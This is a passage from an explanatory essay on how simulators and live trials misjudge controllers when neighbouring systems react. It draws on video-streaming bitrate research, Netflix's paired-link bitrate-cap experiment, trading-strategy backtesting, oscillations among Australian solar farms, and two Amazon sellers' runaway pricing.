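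One reason is that a sender needs time to find out how much capacity is free and, if it competes with other flows, to reach its share. A small chunk may arrive before that happens. Suppose a link carries 8 megabits per second (Mbps) and every download loses a quarter of a second at the start. A 1-megabit chunk takes 0.375 seconds, for a measured throughput of 2.7 Mbps, while a 6-megabit chunk takes 1 second, for 6 Mbps. If the recorded algorithm chose small chunks, the simulator uses 2.7 Mbps throughout and predicts 2.25 seconds for the large chunk. With 2 seconds of video in each chunk, the simulated buffer shrinks until the video stalls, though a real buffer would gain a second per chunk.

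In this example, a recording from a cautious algorithm makes a more ambitious one look worse than it is. The error comes from the path's ordinary response to the controller, without any neighbor adapting or being retuned or replaced. Puffer's data don't show how much of that response comes from competing flows and how much from the sender's own slow start.

When Alomar and colleagues simulated BBA on recordings from BOLA2's viewers, the predicted buffer levels resembled those of BOLA2's viewers more than those of BBA's viewers. A neural network trained on the same kind of recordings to model the buffer's behavior produced the same error.

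### How CausalSim corrects a recording

CausalSim treats the measured throughput m as the joint result of the controller's action a and a hidden path condition u, such as the capacity of the link:

m = F(a, u).

The aim is to estimate u for every recorded chunk, hold it fixed, and work out what m would have been with a different action. This is difficult because nobody has measured u or knows F.

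In the simplest case there are two chunk sizes, and throughput is m = a · u, where a depends on the chunk size and u on the path. Suppose viewers were randomly assigned to two groups, and the group that always received small chunks averaged 3 Mbps while the group that always received large chunks averaged 6 Mbps. Because assignment was random, the average of u is about the same in both groups, so a must be twice as high for large chunks. If a small chunk was recorded at 2 Mbps, a large chunk sent at the same moment would therefore have reached 4 Mbps, although nobody observed both sizes at that moment.

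On real paths, no single ratio fits every link. In the quarter-second example, going from the small chunk to the large one raises measured throughput by 125% on an 8 Mbps link but by only 20% on a 1 Mbps link. Alomar and colleagues prove that the missing values can still be recovered with r hidden factors under certain conditions. Among them, each step must supply at least r measurements, and the trial must include at least r algorithms for every possible action, with sufficiently different behavior. Puffer's ten versions would require at least ten algorithms, but they trained on four. Their practical method therefore uses neural networks, without the theorem's guarantee.

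It has three networks:

1. The extractor takes the action and the measured throughput and outputs an estimate of u.
2. The discriminator takes this estimate and outputs a guess at which algorithm the viewer had.
3. The predictor takes the estimate, the current buffer level and an action, and outputs the next buffer level.

Training rewards the extractor for estimates that make the predictor accurate and leave the discriminator no better than chance at identifying the algorithm. A correct estimate of u should contain no information about the algorithm, because random assignment made the two independent. Without the discriminator, the extractor could pass on the measured throughput, which would fit the recordings well but carry the old algorithm's influence into every simulation. To simulate a new algorithm, CausalSim keeps the estimated u for each chunk and computes the buffer one step at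 a time with the new algorithm's choices.

Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim by leaving one algorithm out of the training data and predicting its stall rate, the share of time that the video spends paused. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay and 29% to 187% for the plain neural network. CausalSim ranked BOLA1 and BOLA2 in the wrong order, but their real results were close.

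These figures compare group averages because real data don't include what the same viewer would have experienced with another algorithm. In a synthetic streaming environment, where that outcome is known for every step, CausalSim's average error was about 5%, compared with about 10% for the other two simulators.

CausalSim also tested a prediction on live viewers. BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer, and poor settings were the suspected cause. The paper simulated more than 150 variants in two days. CausalSim predicted that a retuned BOLA1 would stall less than BBA, while ordinary replay predicted that it would stall 34% more. On Puffer, the retuned version stalled about 30% less than BBA, so a developer who relied on replay would have wrongly rejected it.

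The test covered only one variant, and its picture quality was too variable to distinguish from BBA's. Puffer's viewers and networks had also changed since the recordings. The result is therefore better evidence for the direction of CausalSim's prediction than for its size, although the size was not far off. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new variant, and BBA actually stalled 43% more.

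### What CausalSim holds fixed

CausalSim assumes that the controller's actions don't affect the hidden condition u, which includes the number of competing flows and the congestion-control software they use. The competing flows may therefore take a different share of the link when the controller requests a larger chunk, but their number and software stay the same.

Suppose someone in the same household is watching a second video service. If Puffer's algorithm starts choosing larger chunks, the other player may switch to a smaller version, so Puffer's next chunks would compete with different traffic. CausalSim would still use the competition it inferred from the original recording. A neighbor that keeps learning would also violate the assumption, but more slowly. If someone retunes or replaces the neighbors after the trial, the inferred u reflects conditions that no longer exist. Alomar and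 colleagues recommend collecting new randomized data in such cases.

CausalSim predicted the performance of hand-written algorithms. Alomar and colleagues mention reinforcement learning inside CausalSim as future work. Their results therefore show that plain replay can misjudge a finished policy, but they don't show how much training on corrected traces would improve one.

### Training on the live service

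Yan and colleagues instead collected training data from the service where the controller would run. In their algorithm, Fugu, a neural network predicts how long a chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional planner uses those predictions to choose versions. The network takes the proposed chunk's size as an input, so its predictions can account for throughput that varies with size.

Over about eight months, Puffer compared Fugu with four other algorithms:

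| Algorithm | How it was made | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Predictor trained on Puffer's data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Hand-written | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | Hand-written | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Hand-written | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve is a learned controller trained on replayed throughput traces. Its developers had reported gains of 12% to 25% over earlier algorithms, but on Puffer it did not outperform BBA, a much simpler rule. Pensieve's picture quality was lower, perhaps partly because its reward counted bits per second instead of the quality measure used in the trial. It stalled slightly less, but the difference is hard to distinguish from chance because the 95% margin of error on a stall rate was 13% to 21% of its value, even with at least two and a half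 years of video per algorithm.

Yan and colleagues also retrained one algorithm (apparently Pensieve, the only one of the five that trained in simulation) on throughput traces from Puffer itself instead of other networks, and its results were similar. More representative recordings therefore did not help much. This agrees with the finding that Puffer's throughput traces depend on the algorithm that produced them, although Pensieve's reward could also have limited the benefit.

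In a more direct comparison, reported in a preprint of the study, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) trained a second copy of Fugu in a network emulator, which sent real packets over links whose capacity followed recorded broadband measurements. On Puffer, this copy performed far worse than every other algorithm, including the Fugu trained on live data. The two copies had the same design, so the training data must have made the difference. However, the emulated links differed from Puffer's paths in speed as well as in other traffic, so missing neighbors may explain only part of the failure.

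The preprint also reports a test of how quickly live training data go out of date. Fugu normally retrained every day on the previous two weeks of data. In August 2019, the researchers compared this version with ones that had stopped training in February, March, April and May, and found no significant difference. Any changes in neighbors on those paths over the six months did not make the older predictors noticeably worse.

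The trial could only have detected a large decline. Each version streamed 106 to 131 days of video. If the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, it would have been roughly 20% to 40% of the stall rate. Yan and colleagues warn that a surprising change could still make Fugu fail before anyone retrained it. They also don't know whether a Fugu trained on their one server, with viewers in one country, would work elsewhere. Research on field tests for learned bitrate algorithms has continued, for instance in the workshop paper *Into the Wild* (2025).

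### The Netflix paired-link experiment

A live trial has real neighbors, but if the trial is small, nearly all of them still run the old controller. This hardly matters for Puffer, because its viewers, about 60 at a time on average, are spread across the United States and probably seldom share a bottleneck. It matters more for a service whose traffic fills whole links, because adopting a new controller everywhere also changes the neighbors of every session.

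*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) begins with a laboratory demonstration of the problem. Ten applications share a link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), which TCP divides about equally among connections. If one application opens two connections and the others open one each, it gets 2/11 of the link, or 1.8 Gbps, and the others get 0.9 Gbps each. If all ten open two, each gets 1 Gbps, the same as when each opens one.

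An A/B test gives a new method to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. In such a test, a second connection would appear to double throughput. Giving everyone a second connection would not increase throughput, and in the laboratory it tripled the share of data that senders had to retransmit. Spang and colleagues found a similarly misleading result with the congestion-control protocols BBR and Cubic. When one connection in ten used a different protocol from the rest, it looked much faster, whichever protocol it used. But throughput was the same whether all ten used BBR or all ten used Cubic.

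Their field experiment tested a cap on video bitrates that Netflix introduced early in the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce load on the internet. Netflix's traffic fell by 25% in many countries, and congestion eased for several internet providers. Yet when the researchers capped a fraction of the traffic to a very congested network, the capped sessions had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than the uncapped sessions, as if the cap made congestion worse.

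To find out why, they used two 100 Gbps links between Netflix and one internet provider. Both carried similar traffic and regularly became congested in the evening. For five days they capped 95% of sessions on the first link and 5% on the second, about 14 million sessions in all. They could then compare capped with uncapped sessions on the same link, as an A/B test does, or compare capped sessions on the first link with uncapped sessions on the second:

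| Measure | Capped against uncapped, same link | Capped on first link against uncapped on second |
|---|---|---|
| Average throughput | 5% lower in both tests | 12% higher |
| Minimum round-trip time | 5% and 12% higher | 24% lower |
| Delay before the video starts | No significant decrease | 10% lower |
| Video bitrate | About the same as between links | 33% lower |

The A/B tests got even the direction of the effect wrong for throughput and round-trip time. Capped sessions left more room on the link, so congestion began later in the evening and ended earlier. This also helped the uncapped sessions on the same link, whose throughput was 16% higher than that of uncapped sessions on the other link. A comparison within one link can't detect an improvement that both groups share. The tests estimated the change in bitrate well because the cap lowered bitrates directly, whatever the other sessions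 did.

That explains why the A/B tests missed the benefit, but perhaps not why capped sessions appeared slightly worse off. The effect that Alomar and colleagues found on Puffer may have contributed, because capped sessions download smaller chunks, and smaller chunks tend to have lower measured throughput. Spang and colleagues did not test this.

Even in a week without the experiment, the first link had 20% more sessions in which playback stopped to wait for data. But the two links showed no significant difference in throughput or round-trip time, the measures that had reversed. A larger limitation is that only these two of Netflix's thousands of links were suitable, partly because they were so reliably congested. The bias could be close to zero on links with spare capacity.

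The cap was a setting on Netflix's own sessions, so moving from the second link to the first changes that setting for most of a session's neighbors. Small live trials rely on the static-neighbor assumption because they leave those neighbors unchanged. Enlarging the trial doesn't fix this unless it compares sessions with different sets of neighbors. The A/B test with 95% of sessions capped was also wrong because it compared sessions on the same link.

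The bias may matter even more for a controller that learns from such trials. If it runs on 1% of traffic and its reward counts only its own sessions, it can increase that reward by taking capacity from the other 99%. For example, it could learn to open a second connection, but the advantage would disappear once every session did the same.

Few companies have a matched pair of congested links, so Spang and colleagues recommend switchback experiments, which run nearly all of one network's traffic on the new method during randomly chosen periods and on the old method during the rest. They imitated such an experiment by taking some days of their data from the mostly capped link and the rest from the other. The estimates agreed closely with the paired-link results. A simple before-and-after comparison did worse, partly because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic.

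They suggest starting with one-day periods. A day is long enough for queues to settle and most viewing sessions to end, but a neighbor that adapts over several weeks would barely have begun to respond before the method switched back.

### Replaying a market

Firms that develop trading strategies mostly test them by market replay, also called backtesting. The simulator submits historical orders at their recorded times and executes the tested strategy's orders among them. The neighbors are the other traders, who in a real market would have seen the strategy's orders and might have responded. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares market replay with a simulation in which the other traders do respond.

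An exchange keeps a list of unfilled offers called the order book. In one of the paper's examples, the highest bid is $585.33, and the lowest offers to sell are 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98 and 200 at $586.10. An immediate order for 400 shares uses up the first two offers, which raises the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, a common measure of the price, by 8 cents. A replay that keeps an order book, as this one does, can reproduce that first jump but not how traders react afterward.

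Balch and colleagues replayed an hour of real orders, adding purchases at 100 different moments and sales at 100, each for twice the quantity available at the best price. The price jumped and then moved back toward its recorded path, returning fully after the sales but only partly after the purchases. One would expect this whether or not real prices behave that way, because the recorded traders keep submitting orders that suited the original price.

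The interactive market had 100 simulated traders that placed partly random orders based on their own estimates of what the stock was worth. Each simulation ran twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without, so any difference came from that order and the reactions to it. This time the price settled at a new level. The order had changed what the traders owned and therefore what they would pay for more shares, and some of them also reacted to the new quotes.

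The difference would matter to a learned strategy that has to buy a large holding in ten equal blocks. If the price recovers completely after each block, as in replay, the strategy can remove its effect on the price by waiting. But if each purchase leaves the price 4 cents higher, the tenth block starts 36 cents above the original price, and the average block starts 18 cents above. A strategy trained on replay would underestimate this cost, which policy regret includes.

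The experiment shows that the two simulators disagree but does not show which one is right. Order sizes differed between them, and the interactive market was artificial, with simple traders whose rules never changed. Balch and colleagues consider neither method clearly better, though they note that a lasting effect on the price agrees more closely with existing models of large orders.

They also argue that no experiment in a real market could settle the matter definitively, because nobody can observe how the market would have moved without the order. This is true for a single order. Puffer has the same difficulty with single viewers, but it can still compare averages because it assigns viewers at random. A broker could likewise decide at random whether to send an order now or an hour later and compare the price movements, but would probably have to repeat this many times because of ordinary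 price noise.

### When replay is sound

Replay works when the controller's actions are too small to have changed what was recorded. In the order book above, buying 100 shares would leave the best offer at $585.94, so a recorded price is a reasonable guide to what such an order costs, as long as other traders don't react to it.

However, even a controller that is small compared with the whole system can undermine replay if it can change the recorded quantity. A single Puffer viewer has no noticeable effect on the internet, but the throughput measured for that viewer still depended on the bitrate algorithm. Alomar and colleagues point out that the exogenous-trace assumption would hold if the traces contained the network's capacity instead of the throughput each viewer achieved. A designer may therefore be able to keep using replay by recording a different quantity, if it can be measured.

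Replay can also work if the new controller acts much like the recorded one. In about 30% of the comparisons on Puffer, the plain neural network predicted buffer levels slightly better than CausalSim did. The old and new algorithms made similar choices in these cases, and ordinary replay also did well. The errors of both uncorrected simulators grew as the algorithms' choices diverged. The same principle underlies the limit Canevaro and colleagues set on how far their simulated car could stray from the log.

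A controller that barely affects its surroundings in a trial may affect them noticeably if its developer installs thousands of copies. Capping one video session leaves a link as congested as before, but capping 95% of the sessions on a link changed conditions for everyone using it. Likewise, a simulator can treat the recorded electricity price as fixed when it models one home battery, but a hundred thousand batteries all charging when the price is low would raise it.

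## Deployed systems whose neighbors were retuned or replaced

Companies seldom test the controllers they operate as carefully as Netflix tested its bitrate cap. Most evidence about what happens when a deployed controller's neighbors change comes from incident reports. One detailed set concerns solar farms in southeastern Australia. The farms' controllers appear to have been hand-designed, since the reports describe control loops that engineers tune. The case therefore shows how controllers can disturb one another in operation, but not what a controller learns in training.

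### Five solar farms on a weak grid

A solar farm feeds the grid through inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. An inverter's control software repeatedly measures the grid's voltage and adjusts the inverter's current, partly to push the voltage back toward its normal level. Near a large conventional power station, whose heavy spinning generators hold the voltage steady, these adjustments barely change it. Far from such generators, the currents from an inverter and its neighbors shift the voltage that the inverter measures. Engineers call such a grid weak, or low in system strength.

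The West Murray Zone, in northwest Victoria and southwest New South Wales, is a weak grid with many solar farms. In its *West Murray Technical Forum* (2020), the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the power system there, attributes the weakness to low-capacity lines, the high density of inverters, and the zone's location, about 500 kilometers from the main centers of demand and similarly far from conventional generators.

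In September 2019, AEMO restricted five of the solar farms. One of them, Gannawarra, had to cut its output from 50 megawatts (MW) to 25 MW, according to pv magazine's *Australia's AEMO radically curtails output of five large solar farms* (2019). The five farms had a combined capacity of more than 350 MW, and pv magazine's *Grid constraints threaten to curtail more than 1 GW of solar projects* (2020) reports that the restrictions halved their output for over seven months.

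AEMO's *Power System Limitations in North Western Victoria* (2019) explains the decision. AEMO had simulated the Victorian and New South Wales networks in detail, including the solar farms. In the simulation, a fault on a single line, which a grid must be able to withstand, sent the five farms into sustained voltage oscillations beyond the permitted limits. Some of the instability arose only when several farms were online, because each farm's response "interacts with and is exacerbated by the response of the others". This resembles the over-correction of the two pumps that trained alone.

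AEMO also simulated two remedies. Disconnecting some of the inverters made the oscillations smaller, but lowering each farm's output while all its inverters stayed online did not, probably because an inverter keeps reacting to the voltage even when it sends less power. The oscillations therefore depended on how many controllers were responding, and AEMO allowed only half of the inverters to stay online.

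AEMO and the network companies then checked the simulation against the real grid. On November 30 and December 1, 2019, they switched lines in the area and observed the oscillations the model had predicted. This is stronger evidence than most incident reports offer, because the prediction came before the test. The results also suggested that more inverters might have to be disconnected.

This case is closest to replacement among the three changes to a neighbor. As in the cloud experiments, controllers began operating where there had been fewer or none. The new neighbors were ordinary, since all five farms used inverters from the same manufacturer, SMA.

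The farms' engineers may have had little chance to study neighboring farms in advance. AEMO's list of contributing factors includes the confidentiality of each generator's technical parameters and of the source code of all power system models. But in its accounts from 2019 and 2020, AEMO doesn't say what each farm's engineers assumed about the other farms when they chose their original settings. The engineers may have modeled the other farms badly, left them out, or modeled the grid as stronger than it was.

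### Retuning the farms together

To lift the restrictions, AEMO worked with SMA, the network companies and modeling specialists. They put all five farms into one wide-area model and looked for a combination of inverter settings that would improve the behavior of the whole area while each farm still met its own performance standards. This is the hand-tuned counterpart of joint training, because the engineers judged each farm's settings by their effect on the group.

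AEMO's *West Murray Zone Webinar* (2020) describes material changes to both the inverters' settings and their firmware, the software built into them. SMA called the result a new capability. For the other plants on the grid, an update like this can amount to anything from retuning a neighbor to replacing it.

AEMO and the network companies approved the changes in late March 2020. In April, the engineers ran 12 tests of individual farms and four tests across the wider network within five days, according to the chief executive of one farm's developer in AEMO's *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020). AEMO provisionally lifted the restrictions on April 24.

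The retuning was probably the main reason the farms could run at full output. AEMO had also announced that the area needed extra system strength, but it aimed to obtain that by January 2021, months after it lifted the restrictions. The farms were the same and the grid had changed little, but the farms' settings now suited one another.

While the restrictions lasted, AEMO postponed final approval of new generators in the area because it could not assess how a new plant would behave until it knew the final settings of the five existing farms.

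### A second oscillation

Four months after the restrictions ended, a different oscillation appeared. AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations 2020-2021* (2023) reports that it was first identified on August 20, 2020, after a line tripped. The voltage swung 15 to 20 times a second for between a few seconds and several minutes, sometimes without any obvious disturbance on the network. The earlier oscillation had been slower, at about 8 swings a second.

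These swings were usually small. The largest that AEMO recorded at Red Cliffs, a major substation, was 2.2% of the voltage from peak to peak. One episode, on November 16, 2021, lasted about 37 minutes. It continued even after 35 inverters at one solar farm had tripped, according to AEMO's review of the incident, *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations*.

AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025), a joint study with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, looked for the cause, concentrating on the three solar farms near the largest swings. The engineers first simulated each farm alone, connected to an idealized grid made of a perfect voltage source and one line. In weak sunlight, all three tended to oscillate about 17 times a second, and each became unstable if that grid was weak enough.

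But the real grid at all three farms was considerably stronger than that by the usual measure. The single-farm tests therefore didn't explain the oscillations or show which farm mattered most.

The engineers then ran the farms together in a model of the whole zone. The table shows what happened at 17 swings a second when farm 3 was in weak sunlight:

| Farms 1 and 2 | Oscillation with farm 3 in weak sunlight |
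|---|---|
| Both in strong sunlight | Dies away fastest |
| Both disconnected | Dies away, but slowly |
| Both in weak sunlight | Persists |

Farm 3 was the main source, because the oscillation occurred only when it was running in weak sunlight. Farms 1 and 2 helped steady the grid in strong sunlight but turned a fading oscillation into a lasting one in weak sunlight. The number of inverters online is therefore not always the deciding factor.

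Farms 1 and 2 had the same controllers, with the same tuning, in every row of the table, and only their operating conditions differed. An engineer who tested farm 3 beside neighbors in strong sunlight, or with no neighbors, would have seen every oscillation die away. A simulator can therefore include the right neighboring controllers and still miss a failure if it runs them in too few operating conditions.

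The remedy this time was to revise the controls at farm 3 alone. In the simulation, the farm no longer tended to oscillate at 17 swings a second, and in July 2025 AEMO reported that the new controls were performing as expected. In its analysis, AEMO doesn't discuss whether the retuning of April 2020 contributed to the second oscillation. The timing alone is weak evidence that it did, because other plants were also waiting to start up in the zone.

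*Identifying Potential Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Impedance Scan Approach* (Shah, Lu and Modi, 2024), an earlier paper on the same investigation, explains that the single-farm test can't reveal an interaction with another plant's controls because it represents everything outside the farm by one simple circuit with fixed values. Measuring a farm's response under one operating condition took 2 to 4 hours on this idealized grid and 2 to 4 days in the wide-area model, which includes the neighbors.

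### Rules for plants that change

Australia's grid connection rules deal with several of the difficulties that lead designers to accept the static-neighbor assumption. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the rules, introduced a duty on new generators to "do no harm", which it says covers harm to the stability of the power system and to the stable operation of a nearby generating system. The duty did not apply to every plant, and in West Murray some of the shortage of system strength came from plants that had not been required to remedy their effect on the grid when they connected.

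Engineers need models of the neighbors to check for harm. AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) require generators to supply detailed simulation models of their plants, including the control systems. A manufacturer may deliver the model as a black box, so that engineers can run a competitor's controller in the network study without seeing its code or design. Designers of driving policies and cloud controllers usually have no such models.

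The models are still approximations. A farm may have several hundred inverters, but its model should normally contain no more than four units of any one type, each representing many identical ones. AEMO may accept a generic model for old plants whose manufacturers no longer provide support. Owners must validate their models against measurements from the real plant, and AEMO can restrict a plant whose model no longer represents it adequately.

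The local network company then studies the effect of the new plant. Under AEMO's *System Strength Impact Assessment Guidelines* (2024), this study applies to new generating systems and to alterations that could affect system strength. Under the guidelines, a planned neighbor counts as committed only if, among other things, its developer has signed a connection agreement and supplied a detailed model that AEMO and the network company have accepted.

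Keeping such studies up to date can be a lot of work. In early 2020, AEMO issued a new model of the West Murray network whenever a generator connected, and every developer still waiting had to repeat its assessment. If the 15 committed projects in the queue had connected one at a time, and those remaining had repeated their assessments after each connection, they would have needed 120 assessments instead of 15. AEMO proposed assessing projects in a fixed order, so that each would face a known set of neighbors.

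AEMO's *NER 5.3.9 Process Guideline* (2025) explains what an owner must do before altering equipment, firmware or settings at a plant that is already connected. Changes to settings need written approval from both AEMO and the network company. Owners should report firmware changes even if they expect no effect on performance, because an update can change how a controller works internally. If an alteration changes how the plant responds to the grid, the owner must supply a new model and confirm it with tests.

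The process also applies to improvements. A change that makes one farm steadier by its own standards could still make its neighbors less stable. The guideline notes that an owner may not know about wider effects on the power system.

These rules try to keep the static-neighbor assumption true by making sure a neighbor behaves like its model until someone has studied the proposed change. This works best for retuning and replacement, because each happens at a definite time and the controller's owner can report it. A controller that kept learning would fit the process badly, because it might change its response every day. Its owner would have to seek approval repeatedly, freeze the controller between approvals, or show in advance that every change it could make was safe.

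AEMO warned in 2019 that small solar installations, such as rooftop systems, might worsen the oscillations but generally fell outside the assessment process for large generators. The process also depends on an operator with the authority to demand models and disconnect plants. No equivalent body approves every software update to vehicles on public roads or every pricing program used by online shops.

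### Two booksellers

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. He followed the prices and worked out the pattern, and Adweek quotes his description of it from his blog. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

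The product of the two numbers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27% a day and doubled about every three days. On April 18, the price reached $23,698,655.93. Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* recounts that profnath's price dropped to $106.23 the next day and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much. At 27% a day, the climb from $134.97 to the peak would take about 51 days. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) attributes the fall to profnath noticing the price and lowering it.

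Each rule would have looked harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. If the competitor always charged $100, profnath would charge $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and both would hold those prices. The prices kept rising only because each seller based its price on the other's. To prevent this while bordeebook kept its rule, profnath would have had to undercut it by more than 21%.

These two programs apparently responded only to the competitor's price, unlike the sellers discussed earlier, whose demand models left out the competitor. Neither program appears to have had an upper limit on price or any check on whether someone might buy the book.

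The rules seem to have been hand-written, and neither seller changed its rule during the week Eisen tracked them closely. Two fixed rules, each reacting to the other's price, were enough to cause the failure. Eisen inferred the rules from the prices, without access to either program. The same ratios recurred day after day, which is good evidence for the mechanism but doesn't show how the sellers chose the rules or whether they tested them.

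### What incident reports leave open

The booksellers became famous because the price was absurd. If two programs had pushed a $20 book to $60 before one of them reached a limit, probably nobody would have written about it. There is also no count of sellers whose programs react to each other without trouble, so incident reports can't show how often such pairs fail. A runaway price would suggest a serious design problem if it happened to one pair in ten, but a rare oversight if it happened to one in ten million.

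Some failures also go undetected because there are too few instruments. AEMO's *PMU Cost Benefit Analysis for NSW region* (2022) argues for more phasor measurement units, devices that record the state of the grid many times a second. AEMO says that without a live view of oscillations, its control room can't tell whether the system is secure at that moment and may have to restrict generators as a precaution, as it did in West Murray. The number of reported oscillations therefore depends partly on where the operator has installed these units.

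The well-documented West Murray oscillations required a combination of a weak grid, multiple inverters and incompatible settings. Retuning solved the problem, but AEMO expected that strengthening the grid would also have allowed the farms to produce more without oscillations. The success of retuning therefore doesn't prove that the settings were the only cause, much less that the engineers chose them by assuming static neighbors.

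A further obstacle with learned controllers is that companies rarely publish how they trained them. An outsider may see two automated cars block each other without knowing whether their policies were trained beside replayed traffic, reactive traffic or copies of themselves. The blocking could also come from a faulty sensor, a badly chosen reward or a hand-written safety rule that overrides the policy.

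To trace an incident to the static-neighbor assumption, an investigator would need both the training simulator and a record of the incident. The investigator could first run the policy with the real neighbor's controller to reproduce the failure, then with the neighbor used in training to check that the failure disappears. The investigator could then retrain the policy with more realistic neighbors, changing nothing else, to see whether the failure goes away. AEMO could do something close to the first test because it had working models of all the plants involved.

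No public report appears to trace an incident to a simulator with static neighbors. Such failures may be rare, or investigators may lack the models and training records needed to recognize one.
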